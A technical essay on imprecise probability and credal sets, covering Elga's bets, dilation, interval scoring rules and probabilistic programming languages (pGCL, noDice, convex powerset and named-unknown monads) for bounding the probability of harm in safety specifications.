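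Over many uses the average is no longer enough. If the component really failed independently with probability 0.000199 each time, the chance of five or more failures in 1,000 uses would be about 2 in a million. Under the two-model prior it is about 1 in 100, because the worse model would make nearly all such runs bad. A careful Bayesian therefore keeps the whole prior and writes the specification for the period of use that matters. The prior also learns:

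| Evidence | Weight of the worse model | Probability of failure on the next use | Meets the limit of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.000199 | yes |
| the first use fails | 0.50 | 0.0051 | no |
| 1,000 uses without a failure | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 | yes |

A precise Bayesian would pass the component, because the calculation already includes the worse model. Requiring the component to meet the limit under that model would treat a 1 per cent possibility as a certainty.

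A supporter of credal sets would ask where the 0.99 came from. If 99 of every 100 components come from a sound batch, the 0.99 is an ordinary chance, the credal set has one member, and the component passes under either approach. If the 0.99 is somebody's opinion about which model describes the world, the verdict depends on that opinion. With no information about the weights, the upper probability of failure is 0.01 and the component does not pass.

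That last position is hard to sustain over time. A set that allows every weight includes the distribution that gives the worse model a weight of 1. No run of successes can change that weight, so the upper probability is still 0.01 after 1,000 uses without a failure. Bounding the worse model's weight below 1 avoids this. The component passes whenever that weight is at most 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An engineer who can defend "at most 5 per cent" gets an upper probability of 0.000595, which passes and falls towards 0.0001 as successes accumulate. In this example, the two sides need to disagree only if nobody can defend a weight below 9 per cent.

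A single distribution also has practical advantages. It gives one number to compare with the threshold, so the threshold can't fall between a system's lower and upper probabilities. It also makes the expected harm from two subsystems the sum of their separate expected harms, whether or not the subsystems are independent. With a credal set, the sum of separate upper bounds can exceed the upper bound for the combination, as it did for green and blue in Ellsberg's urn, so a verifier that checks subsystems separately can lose precision each time it combines their bounds.

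### Rules for choosing with a credal set

A person with one distribution can choose the option with the highest expected utility. With a set of distributions, that option may differ from one distribution to another, so the person needs a further rule, of which three are common.

- *Maximin expected utility*, also called Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.
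- *E-admissibility*, which comes from Levi, permits an option if at least one distribution in the set ranks it as high as any other.
- *Maximality* rules out an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a forum post that asks readers why they might reject this approach, presents maximality as a natural generalisation of maximising expected value.

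The rules can each permit different choices in the same situation. Suppose the probability of rain lies between 10 and 80 per cent, and someone can choose a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, a ticket that pays $10 if it doesn't, or $4 in cash. The first ticket could be worth as little as $1 on average and the second as little as $2, so maximin requires taking the cash. E-admissibility forbids taking it, because at any probability of rain one of the tickets is worth at least $5 on average. Maximality permits all three choices, because no option beats another at every probability in the range.

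Testing whether the upper probability of harm is at or below a fixed threshold resembles maximin because only the worst distribution affects the result. Unlike maximin, the test does not rank the systems that pass.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for choosing with a credal set is acceptable. He offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other:

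```
Bet A:   lose $10 if H is true,   win $15 if it is false
Bet B:   win $15 if H is true,    lose $10 if it is false
```

The agent knows in advance that both bets will be offered, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the agent thinks about H. An agent with a single probability for H never refuses both, because Bet A is worth taking when that probability is below 60 per cent and Bet B is worth taking when it is above 40 per cent.

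Now suppose the probability of H can be anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The expected gain from Bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that from Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality allow the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so to refuse both.

One of several repairs Elga considers is a rule that the agent should bet at the midpoint of the interval, here 45 per cent. The agent would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too vague to fix a probability should also be too vague to fix a price. A worse fault, which Elga later credited Sarah Moss with pointing out, is that an agent who follows the midpoint rule need not bet like anyone with a single distribution. For example, in Miranda's three-horse race, the midpoints of the horses' intervals are 0.2, 0.325 and 0.45, which add up to 0.975. A bookmaker who sold a £1 ticket on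 each horse at those prices would take 97.5p and pay out £1.

Another repair narrows the agent's interval after each choice, so that refusing Bet A leaves the probability of H between 60 and 80 per cent, and Bet B becomes attractive. Elga replies that a choice of bet is no evidence about the weather, just as putting on a raincoat is no evidence of rain. Or the agent could refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B. Elga compares this agent with one who was offered only Bet B. Both have the same beliefs and face the same possible gains and losses, so he thinks it cannot be irrational for only one of them to refuse. He rejects a rule against irrational sequences of choices for the same reason.

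Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice over time are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that some imprecise models satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against maximin if the agent looks ahead. After accepting Bet A, the agent would also accept Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee $5 while Bet A alone risks a loss. After refusing Bet A, the agent would refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing. The agent therefore accepts Bet A, since $5 is better than nothing.

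The problem mostly goes away if a designer chooses a machine's whole policy before it runs. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both by $5 under every distribution, so all three rules exclude it when the options are complete plans. Checking parts of a policy separately can still cause errors. The worst-case expected gains from the two bets are −$5 and −$7.50, but together they pay exactly $5, so a verifier that required every part to have a non-negative worst case would reject both halves of a safe combination.

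### Dilation and run-time monitoring

Miranda's urns gave an example of dilation, in which new evidence widens the bounds. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed the effect in 1993, and Roger White turned a version of it against imprecise probabilities in 2010. Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y the toss of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability q, and suppose that the tosses are independent. Someone sees both coins and reports only whether they match. For each value of q, Bayes' rule gives

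```
P(X = heads | they match)   =  (q/2) / ( q/2 + (1 − q)/2 )  =  q
P(X = heads | they differ)  =  1 − q
```

Whichever report arrives, the probability that the fair coin landed heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1], because q could be anything from 0 to 1. A person can foresee, before hearing the report, that it will make their precise probability imprecise. A Bayesian with a single, symmetric prior for q stays at 1/2.

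James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, accepts the widening. Once the coins are known to match, the fair coin X landed heads exactly when Y did, so ignorance about Y becomes ignorance about X. The probability of heads for X is q after a report that the coins match and 1 − q after a report that they differ, so the person's beliefs about the pair differ between the two reports even though the bounds for X are the same.

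In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account is untenable because combining it with the Reflection Principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs in White's version of the puzzle. The principle requires people to hold now the opinion they expect to hold later. If Topey is right, a supporter of imprecise credences would have to either find a good reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in that case.

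Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* emphasizes the role of dependence. If X is independent of the report under every distribution in the set, learning the report changes none of the probabilities for X, so dilation cannot occur. In the coin example, X and the report are independent only when q is 1/2. Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* shows that Pedersen and Wheeler's fuller account of when dilation happens is false as stated, but the point about independence follows directly from the definition of independence.

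Dilation may not be unique to credal sets. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a wider class of theories also counts it as rational to lose opinions as evidence arrives. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine changing the update rule and banning sets that dilate as possible remedies. A milder restriction already helps here. If q is restricted to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the report widens the probability of heads only to that interval.

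Dilation can make information harmful to someone who follows maximin. Suppose a bet wins $12 if X lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. Before the report, the bet's expected value is $1, so the person accepts. After either report, the worst-case expected value is −$10, so the person refuses and gets nothing. A person who foresees this would pay up to $1 not to hear the report. The best plan made in advance is to accept the bet whatever the report, but a person who updates and then applies maximin again will not follow it. The update rule of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, is meant to keep later choices consistent with such a plan.

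| Rule | Elga's bets, taken one at a time | The $12 bet, after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | accept both if the agent looks ahead | must refuse, so will pay to avoid the report |
| E-admissibility | may refuse both | may accept or refuse |
| Maximality | may refuse both | may accept or refuse |

The same thing can happen to a monitor that updates a bound on harm while a system runs. Suppose a dangerous fault has a known probability of 10⁻⁵ on each run, and the monitor reads a warning light whose connection with the fault nobody has studied. The light might be on only when there is a fault, or off only when there is one, so the upper probability of a fault rises to 1 in either case. If the monitor shuts the system down whenever the bound exceeds a threshold of 10⁻⁴, it will therefore do so on every run.

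Designers could tell the monitor to ignore the light. The original bound of 10⁻⁵ would still hold as an average over all runs, but it would give little information about a particular run on which the light came on. A precise Bayesian who assumed that the light was unrelated to the fault would also stay at 10⁻⁵. If the light came on only with a fault, that figure would be too low by a factor of 100,000 whenever the light was on. It would be better to study the light. If tests show that neither reading is more than ten times as likely with a fault as without one, the upper probability stays just below 10⁻⁴ after either reading, and the system can keep running.

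### Scoring interval forecasts

Probabilities in a world model often come from experts or other models, so it would help to have a score that rewards honest reports. The Brier score does this for single probabilities. A forecaster who thinks the probability of rain is 60 per cent gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting 60 per cent. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*.

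Extending it to intervals is harder. Seidenfeld and colleagues first try a penalty based on whichever end of the interval is closer to the truth, but the forecast [0, 1] then always gets a perfect score despite being the least informative. They next add a penalty equal to the interval's width. The forecast [0.25, 0.75] now receives a penalty of 9/16 whatever happens, while 0.5 receives only 1/4, so a forecaster whose honest forecast is the interval does better by pretending to be precise. They prove that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for intervals. Their 2012 journal paper is the usual reference for the theorem.

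Philosophers disagree about what follows. Joyce holds both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should sometimes be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly generalised version of the theorem to argue that he can't consistently hold both views. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) write in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that a further impossibility result, published by Miriam Schoenfield in 2017, shows that any continuous score either degenerates or fails to calibrate in natural decision contexts. They also describe Jason Konek's response, a family of scores that depend on how the forecaster weighs the best case against the worst.

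The impossibility does less damage to a safety specification than it might seem, because a pass rule needs only the upper probability of harm. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that either end of an interval can be elicited on its own from a forecaster who uses maximin. For the upper end y, the penalty is (1 − y)² + 1 if the event happens and y² if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is

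```
y² + 2p(1 − y)
```

which is largest when p is at the top of the forecaster's interval. The report that minimises this worst case is the top of the interval itself. To obtain both ends, they apply one score first and use the other only to break ties. This is strictly proper for maximin, and also for a forecaster who applies maximin to the E-admissible options, but the result is a pair of numbers in order of priority instead of one score.

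Other answers consider the person who will use the forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecast by the losses from the actions it leads to, when the user chooses by the worst case. They assume that the data come from a set of distributions, and they measure performance under the worst of these. No fixed forecast then scores better than this true set, though another may tie with it. If everyone knows the loss function in advance and the best action is unique, a single distribution can tie with the set, namely the distribution in it that makes the decision hardest. This gives some support to the precise side, but finding that distribution requires the set. If the loss function is unknown, every rival forecast does strictly worse than the true set under some loss function.

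A forecast can also score best and still understate the losses its user should expect. Fröhlich and Williamson conclude that a set of distributions can give good recommendations without trustworthy statements of uncertainty, although the two go together for single distributions.

Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility with a lottery. The forecaster reports a set of distributions and receives a share of the user's eventual gain. The user then draws at random which mixture of the set's extreme distributions to act on. If every mixture has some chance of being drawn and every distribution has a unique best action, a false report risks a worse action, so honesty is the uniquely best policy. A safety authority would have trouble adopting this scheme, because it would have to act on a randomly chosen distribution when its own rule is to act on the worst one.

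Testing intervals against outcomes also favours vagueness. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a series of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones, so forecasting [0, 1] every time guarantees a pass. The test can also be too strict for rare harms. If 1,000 systems each have an upper probability of harm of 10⁻⁴, the upper sum is 0.1, so a single harmful event makes the forecasts fail. Yet if the systems are independent and each one's probability of harm equals its upper bound, the chance of at least one harmful event is nearly 10 per cent.

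## Combining chance with worst-case choice in a program

Nobody could list by hand the distributions in the credal set for a power grid or a hospital. A modeller would instead write a program that describes how the system behaves, and the program would denote the set. The older way to design a language for such programs is to take one with coin flips and add an unlabelled choice between two commands, with no probability attached. An imaginary adversary makes the choice, and a bound on harm has to hold whatever the adversary does.

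### The guarded command language

Edsger Dijkstra's guarded command language, from 1975, had worst-case choice but no probabilities. In *Developing and reasoning about probabilistic programs in pGCL*, McIver and Morgan (2006) explain that this choice represents either not knowing which program fragment will run or deliberately leaving that open. Dexter Kozen later replaced Dijkstra's choice with a probabilistic one. As *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) recounts, Morgan, McIver and their colleagues then restored the original choice alongside Kozen's. Their language, pGCL, lets a programmer state that an event's probability lies between a lower and an upper bound.

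In pGCL, `A [p] B` runs A with probability p and B otherwise, and `A □ B` lets the adversary pick A or B. For each starting state, a program gives a set of distributions over final states.

A proof about the program doesn't have to compute this set. It starts from a *post-expectation* f, a number that depends on the final state, such as 1 if someone is harmed and 0 if not. The *weakest pre-expectation* wp(C, f) is the average value of f after running the program C when the adversary makes that average as small as possible. These rules compute it:

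```
wp(x := e, f)               =  f with e in place of x
wp(A ; B, f)                =  wp(A, wp(B, f))
wp(A [p] B, f)              =  p · wp(A, f) + (1 − p) · wp(B, f)
wp(A □ B, f)                =  min( wp(A, f), wp(B, f) )
wp(if b then A else B, f)   =  wp(A, f) if b is true, wp(B, f) if b is false
```

Because of the second rule, the calculation runs from the last command to the first. It takes a weighted average at each coin flip and a minimum at each adversarial choice. Loops need another rule, which takes the least solution of an equation.

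The result is a function of the starting state, so one calculation can cover infinitely many cases. In an example from Morgan (1998), a program sets x to −y with probability 1/3 and to y otherwise. The probability that x ends up at or above zero is 1/3 if y is negative, 1 if y is zero and 2/3 if y is positive. Dalrymple's preferred guarantee, which must hold for every initial condition in an infinite family, needs this kind of result.

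Researchers call the version with a minimum *demonic* and the version with a maximum *angelic*. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses the angelic version and notes that the demonic one is more common. The names fit when f measures something good. If f measures harm, the maximum is the pessimistic choice and gives the upper probability that a safety specification needs.

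Suppose a component comes from one of two suppliers and nobody knows which. One supplier's parts are faulty with probability 0.1 and the other's with probability 0.3, and a fault causes harm half the time:

```
( (fault := true [0.1] fault := false)  □  (fault := true [0.3] fault := false) ) ;
if fault then (harm := true [0.5] harm := false) else harm := false
```

Let f be 1 if `harm` is true and 0 otherwise. Working backwards, we find that the pre-expectation of the second line is 0.5 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. The two sides of the first line then give 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The minimum and maximum of these are the lower and upper probabilities of harm, 0.05 and 0.15.

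A computer can check such calculations. Hurd, McIver and Morgan (2005), in *Probabilistic guarded commands mechanized in HOL*, built pGCL's logic into HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

### Monads for chance and choice

The pre-expectation rules give bounds on one quantity at a time. To describe a program's full meaning, language designers usually use a monad, which consists of a collection of possible meanings for each result type and two operations, *return* and *bind*. For a result type X, the collection contains the possible meanings of programs that return an X. *Return* gives the meaning of a program that only returns a value. *Bind* combines the meaning of one program with the meaning of the next, which may depend on the first program's result.

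These parts must satisfy some laws. Adding a step that only returns a value must change nothing, and how steps are grouped must not matter, so A;(B;C) must mean the same as (A;B);C. Programmers rely on the second law whenever they move consecutive lines into a separate function.

In the monad for ordinary probability, meanings are distributions. In the monad for choice without probability, they are sets of possible results. An obvious way to combine the two is to use sets of distributions. To sequence two programs, the adversary picks a distribution p from the first program's set and then, for each result x, a distribution qₓ from the set for the second program after x. The combined distribution is

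```
r(y)  =  Σₓ p(x) · qₓ(y)
```

If the sets can be arbitrary, this rule breaks the law about grouping. For example, a program might toss a fair coin, discard the result and then let the adversary answer yes or no. If the first two steps are grouped, they have only one possible outcome, so the adversary picks one answer and the probability of yes is 0 or 1. If the last two steps are grouped, the adversary picks an answer for each result of the toss. It can answer yes after heads and no after tails, so the probability of yes can also be 1/2.

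Requiring the sets to be convex removes the discrepancy, because the probability of yes can then be anything from 0 to 1 under either grouping. This gives the *convex powerset of distributions monad*. A program denotes a non-empty convex set of distributions, *return* maps a value to the set containing only the distribution that gives that value probability 1, and the formula above defines *bind*.

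Gürtler and Kaminski's OOPSLA paper *noDice* (2026) uses convex sets in this way for a new language, also called noDice. The language extends Dice, a probabilistic language, with a command `nflip()` that returns true or false with no probability attached. Programs without `nflip()` mean the same as they do in Dice.

The standard general method for combining the two monads needs a *distributive law*, a rule that turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions and is compatible with *return* and *bind* in both monads. As Gürtler and Kaminski report, Varacca and Winskel showed in 2006 that the usual monads for sets and distributions have no such law. A designer therefore can't get a well-behaved language by combining them directly, and has to change one of them or accept a weaker connection.

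Goy and Petrişan took the second approach in 2020. Their *weak distributive law* drops one of the compatibility conditions and yields the convex powerset monad. Under this law, an adversary choosing between yes and no can also randomise between them, whereas the full condition would allow only certain yes and certain no. The extra mixtures leave the bounds unchanged, as with Ellsberg's urn.

Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli described the same monad by a short list of equations. Let `t + u` be a program that tosses a fair coin to decide between t and u. Coin tosses with any bias obey the usual laws of weighted averages. The adversary's choice doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the options, and a choice between two copies of the same program is equal to that program. One more law connects the two kinds of choice:

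```
t + (u □ v)  =  (t + u) □ (t + v)
```

The adversary's choice matters only if the coin selects the right-hand side, so it makes no difference whether the adversary chooses before or after the toss. The equations are complete: two programs built from these choices denote the same convex set exactly when the equations prove them equal. A designer can therefore give a compiler or proof checker a fixed list of safe rewriting rules. The rules also imply convexity:

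```
t □ u  =  (t □ u) + (t □ u)  =  t □ (t + u) □ (u + t) □ u  =  t □ u □ (t + u)
```

Offering the adversary a coin toss between t and u as a third option thus changes nothing.

### A guessing game

The convex powerset monad is not commutative, so the order of two steps can matter even if neither uses the other's result. Consider a game in which the adversary guesses how a fair coin lands:

```
guess first:   (guess := H □ guess := T) ;  (coin := H [0.5] coin := T)
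coin first:    (coin := H [0.5] coin := T) ;  (guess := H □ guess := T)
```

Let f be 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the first program, the coin matches either guess with probability 1/2, so the minimum and maximum probabilities of a right guess are both 1/2. In the second program, one guess is right and the other wrong once the coin has landed. The adversary can always guess right or always guess wrong, so the minimum probability is 0 and the maximum is 1.

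The difference comes from the rule for *bind*, which lets the adversary pick a separate distribution for each earlier result. Gürtler and Kaminski give a similar example with a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. The probability that the choice matches the coin lies in [1/3, 2/3] if the choice comes first and in [0, 1] if it comes second, because a choice in noDice can depend only on earlier results. Since order matters, Gürtler and Kaminski had to specify that noDice evaluates function arguments from left to right.

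Modellers can easily put the random choice and the worst-case choice in the wrong order. Suppose one of two valves has a crack, nobody knows which, and an inspector tosses a fair coin to decide which valve to check. The inspector misses the crack with probability exactly 1/2. But if the modeller writes the toss before the choice of the crack's position, the program allows that position to depend on the result of the toss. The upper probability of missing the crack then rises to 1, a sound but useless bound.

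The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a saboteur watches the inspector and then damages the other valve, the inspector always misses the damage. A model that puts the saboteur's choice before the toss would give a probability of only 1/2 that the inspector misses it, and a verifier could approve a system that it should reject.

### Opponents that react

The saboteur example shows why somemight want a language without commutativity. Many unknowns in a safety model are decisions by people or machines that respond to what happens. A guarantee that assumes they decide in advance would not protect against an opponent who waits. Such unknowns are best modeled as an adversary that sees earlier outcomes, with the order of the steps showing what it knows when it chooses.

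One program that Gürtler and Kaminski test is a protocol in which two parties exchange commitments to a contract with help from a trusted third party. They treat one party as a bad actor and calculate the highest probability that the other party commits while the bad actor does not. A bad actor can wait for each message before choosing its next move, so a model in which it chose all its moves at the start could understate the risk.

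They also describe a vehicle crossing a runway as a plane approaches. The vehicle can be to the left of the runway, on it, or to its right, and it starts on the left. At each of three time steps, it moves one position to the right with probability 0.5 if it drives slowly and 0.75 if it drives fast. Its choice of speed has no assigned probability. A sensor reports the vehicle's position correctly 90 per cent of the time and otherwise reports one of the three positions at random.

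Given the readings "left", "on the runway" and "right", noDice computes a probability of at most about 3.6 per cent that the vehicle is still on the runway. In the worst case, the vehicle drives slowly at every step, except that it drives fast at the last step if it is still on the left, so the choice of speed depends on where its earlier moves have taken it. Replacing each unknown choice of speed with a fair coin flip would give a probability of about 2.2 per cent.

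Reactive choice also suits developing programs in stages, which is what McIver and Morgan designed pGCL for. A programmer can leave a decision open, prove that the unfinished program is correct and write the missing part later. The new code may use anything the program has computed by then, including the results of coin tosses, so the proof has to cover choices that depend on those results. Liell-Cock and Staton, who want a commutative language for imprecise probability, accept that commutativity may matter less for developing programs in this way.

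A user of noDice can still model an unknown that does not react, such as the crack in the valve, by putting its `nflip()` before every coin toss. But no ordering works for some combinations of unknowns. Suppose two operators work at separate sites, and each sees a local alarm that goes off at random but not the other site's alarm. Each operator's decision must come after their own alarm and before the other's, and no sequence satisfies this for both operators. If each decision follows its own alarm, at least one operator in the model can react to an alarm that they cannot see in reality, so the bounds may be wider than necessary.

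### Why commutativity can't simply be added

A designer might try to avoid the problem by declaring that steps can always be swapped when neither uses the other's result. Liell-Cock and Staton explain, with an argument that goes back to the mathematicians Eckmann and Hilton, why this fails for unlabelled choices. They consider three kinds of law:

```
commutativity:   (s □ t) + (u □ v)  =  (s + u) □ (t + v)      (between □ and +)
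idempotence:     t + t  =  t           t □ t  =  t
symmetry:        t + u  =  u + t       t □ u  =  u □ t
```

On the left of the commutativity law the coin lands before the adversary chooses, and on the right the adversary chooses first. Idempotence means that a choice between two identical programs makes no difference, and symmetry means that the order of the options doesn't matter. Together, these laws imply:

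```
t □ u  =  (t □ u) + (t □ u)      idempotence of +
       =  (t □ u) + (u □ t)      symmetry of □
       =  (t + u) □ (u + t)      commutativity
       =  (t + u) □ (t + u)      symmetry of +
       =  t + u                  idempotence of □
```

The unknown choice has turned into a fair coin toss. A language that kept all of these laws would assign equal probability to both options in every Knightian choice, so it would no longer have imprecise probability.

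The guessing game shows that the commutativity step is at fault. Let t mean that the guess is right and u that it is wrong. In the second line, the coin lands first, and the adversary's first option is right after heads and its second option is right after tails. In the third line, the adversary guesses first. The commutativity law equates these two programs, although the probability of a right guess is the interval [0, 1] in the second line and exactly 1/2 in the third.

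Each design therefore has to give something up. The convex powerset monad gives up the commutativity law but keeps idempotence and symmetry. Varacca and Winskel's monad of indexed valuations gives up the commutativity law and `t + t = t`. Tossing a coin and ignoring the result can then change a program's meaning, so such a language does not contain ordinary probability as a sub-calculus. Monads based on random collections of results, which suit databases better than they suit imprecise probability, give up the commutativity law and `t □ t = t`. Liell-Cock and Staton keep commutativity by naming each unknown and restricting the symmetry of □.

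### Conditioning in noDice

Safety models also need to account for evidence. In noDice, the command `observe(e)` gives probability 0 to every run of the program in which e is false. Once the whole program has finished, the language rescales each remaining distribution so that it adds up to 1. This applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set.

In one of the examples that Gürtler and Kaminski give, the adversary chooses whether x is true, and then y is true with probability 2/3. The program observes that at least one of them is true. If the adversary makes x true with probability p, then

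```
P(y is true | x or y is true)  =  (2/3) / (2/3 + p/3)  =  2 / (2 + p)
```

so the probability lies between 2/3 and 1.

If the evidence has probability 0 under some ways of resolving the adversary's choices, noDice gives every result probability 0 in those cases. Those cases then don't affect an upper probability, just as in regular extension, provided the evidence is possible in at least one case. But if the evidence is impossible whatever the adversary does, the upper probability of harm is 0 and any system would pass, as with an empty credal set. A verifier should therefore first check that the evidence is possible.

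Conditioning also means that a verifier cannot work out the adversary's best choice from one part of a program. Gürtler and Kaminski demonstrate this with a program that can be read as a safety example:

```
toss a fair coin
  heads:  harm occurs with probability 0.75
  tails:  the adversary picks A or B
            A:  observe an event of probability 0.5,    then harm has probability 0.5
            B:  observe an event of probability 0.05,   then harm has probability 0.05
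```

If only the tails branch is considered, an adversary who wants to cause harm should pick A. For the whole program, the probabilities of harm given the observations are

```
A:   (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5)   / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)    =  0.667
B:   (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05)   =  0.717
```

B is the better choice for the adversary because its observation rarely succeeds, so in most of the remaining runs the coin landed heads, where harm is more likely. A verifier that made the choice by looking only at the tails branch would report 0.667, which is not a sound upper bound because the true upper probability is higher.

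For the same reason, adding a rule for `observe` to the rules for weakest pre-expectations does not work. These rules build up the answer from the parts of a program, and Gürtler and Kaminski cite a 2018 result by Olmedo and colleagues that no rules of this kind can handle both adversarial choice and conditioning.

Gürtler and Kaminski instead translate the whole program into a *Markov decision process*, a model in which a decision-maker picks an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. Here, the decision-maker is the adversary. An algorithm searches for the strategy that gives a chosen result its highest probability, given that all the observations succeed. Gürtler and Kaminski prove that this maximum equals the upper probability that the program's meaning defines. The method works only for programs without loops or continuous quantities, so it excludes many of the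 models ARIA wants to support.

### ARIA's three candidates

In the footnote to his request for a single monad, Dalrymple named the convex powerset monad and two close relatives: the C↓ monad of Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, and the "homogeneous ultracontribution" monad, which Kosoy and Appel developed for infra-Bayesianism.

He notes in an appendix to his thesis that these two have much the same structure, although their inventors worked independently. Both use *subdistributions*, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. In the C↓ monad, the missing probability represents runs that never finish. If a set in either monad contains a subdistribution, it also contains every version of it with some of the probability removed. Removing probability never makes harm more likely, so these extra members do not affect the upper probability of harm.

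None of the three is commutative. The appendix calls this "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming" and records that participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, wondered whether variable names could help define a commutative version.

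## Giving each unknown a name

Within a few months, the programme's community had turned the workshop participants' idea about variable names into a commutative monad that combines chance with worst-case choice, according to ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024). Staton gave a short talk on it at ARIA's second meeting, in Birmingham in March 2024. A discussion group there left three questions open: how to implement the names, which programs with names to treat as equal, and whether the names help in practice. Liell-Cock and Staton's 2024 paper largely settles the second question, and their 2026 library gives one answer to the first. The third remains open because the published examples are small.

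Under the proposal, a modeller writes `knight(a)` instead of `knight` for a draw from an urn of unknown composition, where `a` names that unknown. Two draws with the same name give the same value, and draws with different names are unrelated.

### Two requirements and two programs

Liell-Cock and Staton start from two requirements on a language. The first is that a user can, without changing the program's meaning, swap two steps if neither uses the other's result and delete a step if nothing uses its result. A data-flow diagram, with boxes for steps and wires for results, then describes a program completely, because the order in which someone draws the boxes doesn't matter. Languages with mutable memory fail this requirement because one step can overwrite what another reads, but their language assigns each variable only once.

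Second, the usual laws of if-then-else hold. In particular, if both branches begin with the same step, a user can move that step in front of the test:

```
if test then (x ← step ; left) else (x ← step ; right)
    =   x ← step ; (if test then left else right)
```

The test must not use x. Programmers make this change routinely when they tidy code.

The next two programs do not name their unknowns. Both toss a fair coin z, and `x ? red : green` means red if x is true and green otherwise.

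```
one unknown:     x ← knight ; z ← coin ;
                 if z then (x ? red : green) else (x ? red : blue)

two unknowns:    x ← knight ; y ← knight ; z ← coin ;
                 if z then (x ? red : green) else (y ? red : blue)
```

In the first program, the result is certainly red if x is true, and green or blue with equal probability if x is false. In the second, x and y can differ, which adds two extreme cases.

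| Program | Corner points, as probabilities of (red, green, blue) | Shape in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| one unknown | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) | line segment |
| two unknowns | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) | quadrilateral |

Every event has the same lower and upper probability under both programs. For instance, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1, and that of green from 0 to 1/2. But the programs differ on a gamble that wins 10 on green and loses 10 on blue. With one unknown, green and blue are always equally likely, so the gamble's expected value is exactly 0. With two unknowns, it can be anything from −5 to 5.

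### How the requirements make the programs equal

Without names, the two requirements turn the first program into the second:

```
    x ← knight ; z ← coin ;
    if z then (x ? red : green) else (x ? red : blue)

=   z ← coin ; x ← knight ;                              swap the first two steps
    if z then (x ? red : green) else (x ? red : blue)

=   z ← coin ;                                           move the draw into both branches
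    if z then (x ← knight ; x ? red : green)
         else (x ← knight ; x ? red : blue)

=   z ← coin ;                                           call the second variable y
    if z then (x ← knight ; x ? red : green)
         else (y ← knight ; y ? red : blue)

=   z ← coin ;                                           add an unused draw to each branch
    if z then (x ← knight ; y ← knight ; x ? red : green)
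         else (x ← knight ; y ← knight ; y ? red : blue)

=   x ← knight ; y ← knight ; z ← coin ;                 move both draws out and swap
    if z then (x ? red : green) else (y ? red : blue)
```

So no language without names can meet both requirements and still distinguish the segment from the quadrilateral. This argument is stronger than the algebraic one about unlabelled choices because it never uses symmetry, so giving up symmetry alone would not separate these two programs. With the convex powerset monad, the derivation fails at its first step because the adversary can choose x separately for heads and tails once the coin has landed. The second program in the chain therefore already gives the quadrilateral.

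The third program is ambiguous because `knight` appears in both branches and the text doesn't specify whether the two draws share an urn. If each unknown has a name, the first program draws `knight(a)`, and moving the draw into the branches puts `knight(a)` in both. Renaming the second variable to y is still harmless, but its value still comes from `knight(a)`. The other steps also remain valid, but reaching the program with two unknowns would require changing that `a` to a `b`, which no law permits.

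Names also block the earlier derivation that turned an unknown choice into a coin toss. That derivation made two copies of a choice and swapped the options in only one of them. If both copies are named `a`, a user can swap the options only by also swapping "true" and "false" for `a` throughout the program. With this restriction on symmetry, all the laws can hold together.

### Programs as tables of distributions

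A program that uses the set of names A and returns a result in X is a function from settings of the names to ordinary distributions:

```
T_A(X)  =  ( 2^A → D(X) )
```

Here 2^A is the set of ways to assign true or false to every name in A, and D(X) is the set of distributions on X. A function of this kind is a table with one row per setting. The program with one unknown has two rows, and the program with two unknowns has four:

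| a | b | Distribution of the result |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | red |
| true | false | red or blue, each with probability 1/2 |
| false | true | green or red, each with probability 1/2 |
| false | false | green or blue, each with probability 1/2 |

To get a credal set from the table, take a distribution p over the settings and average the rows with p as the weights. The credal set contains the result for every possible p:

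```
credal set of t  =  { Σ_s p(s) · t(s)  :  p is any distribution on 2^A }
```

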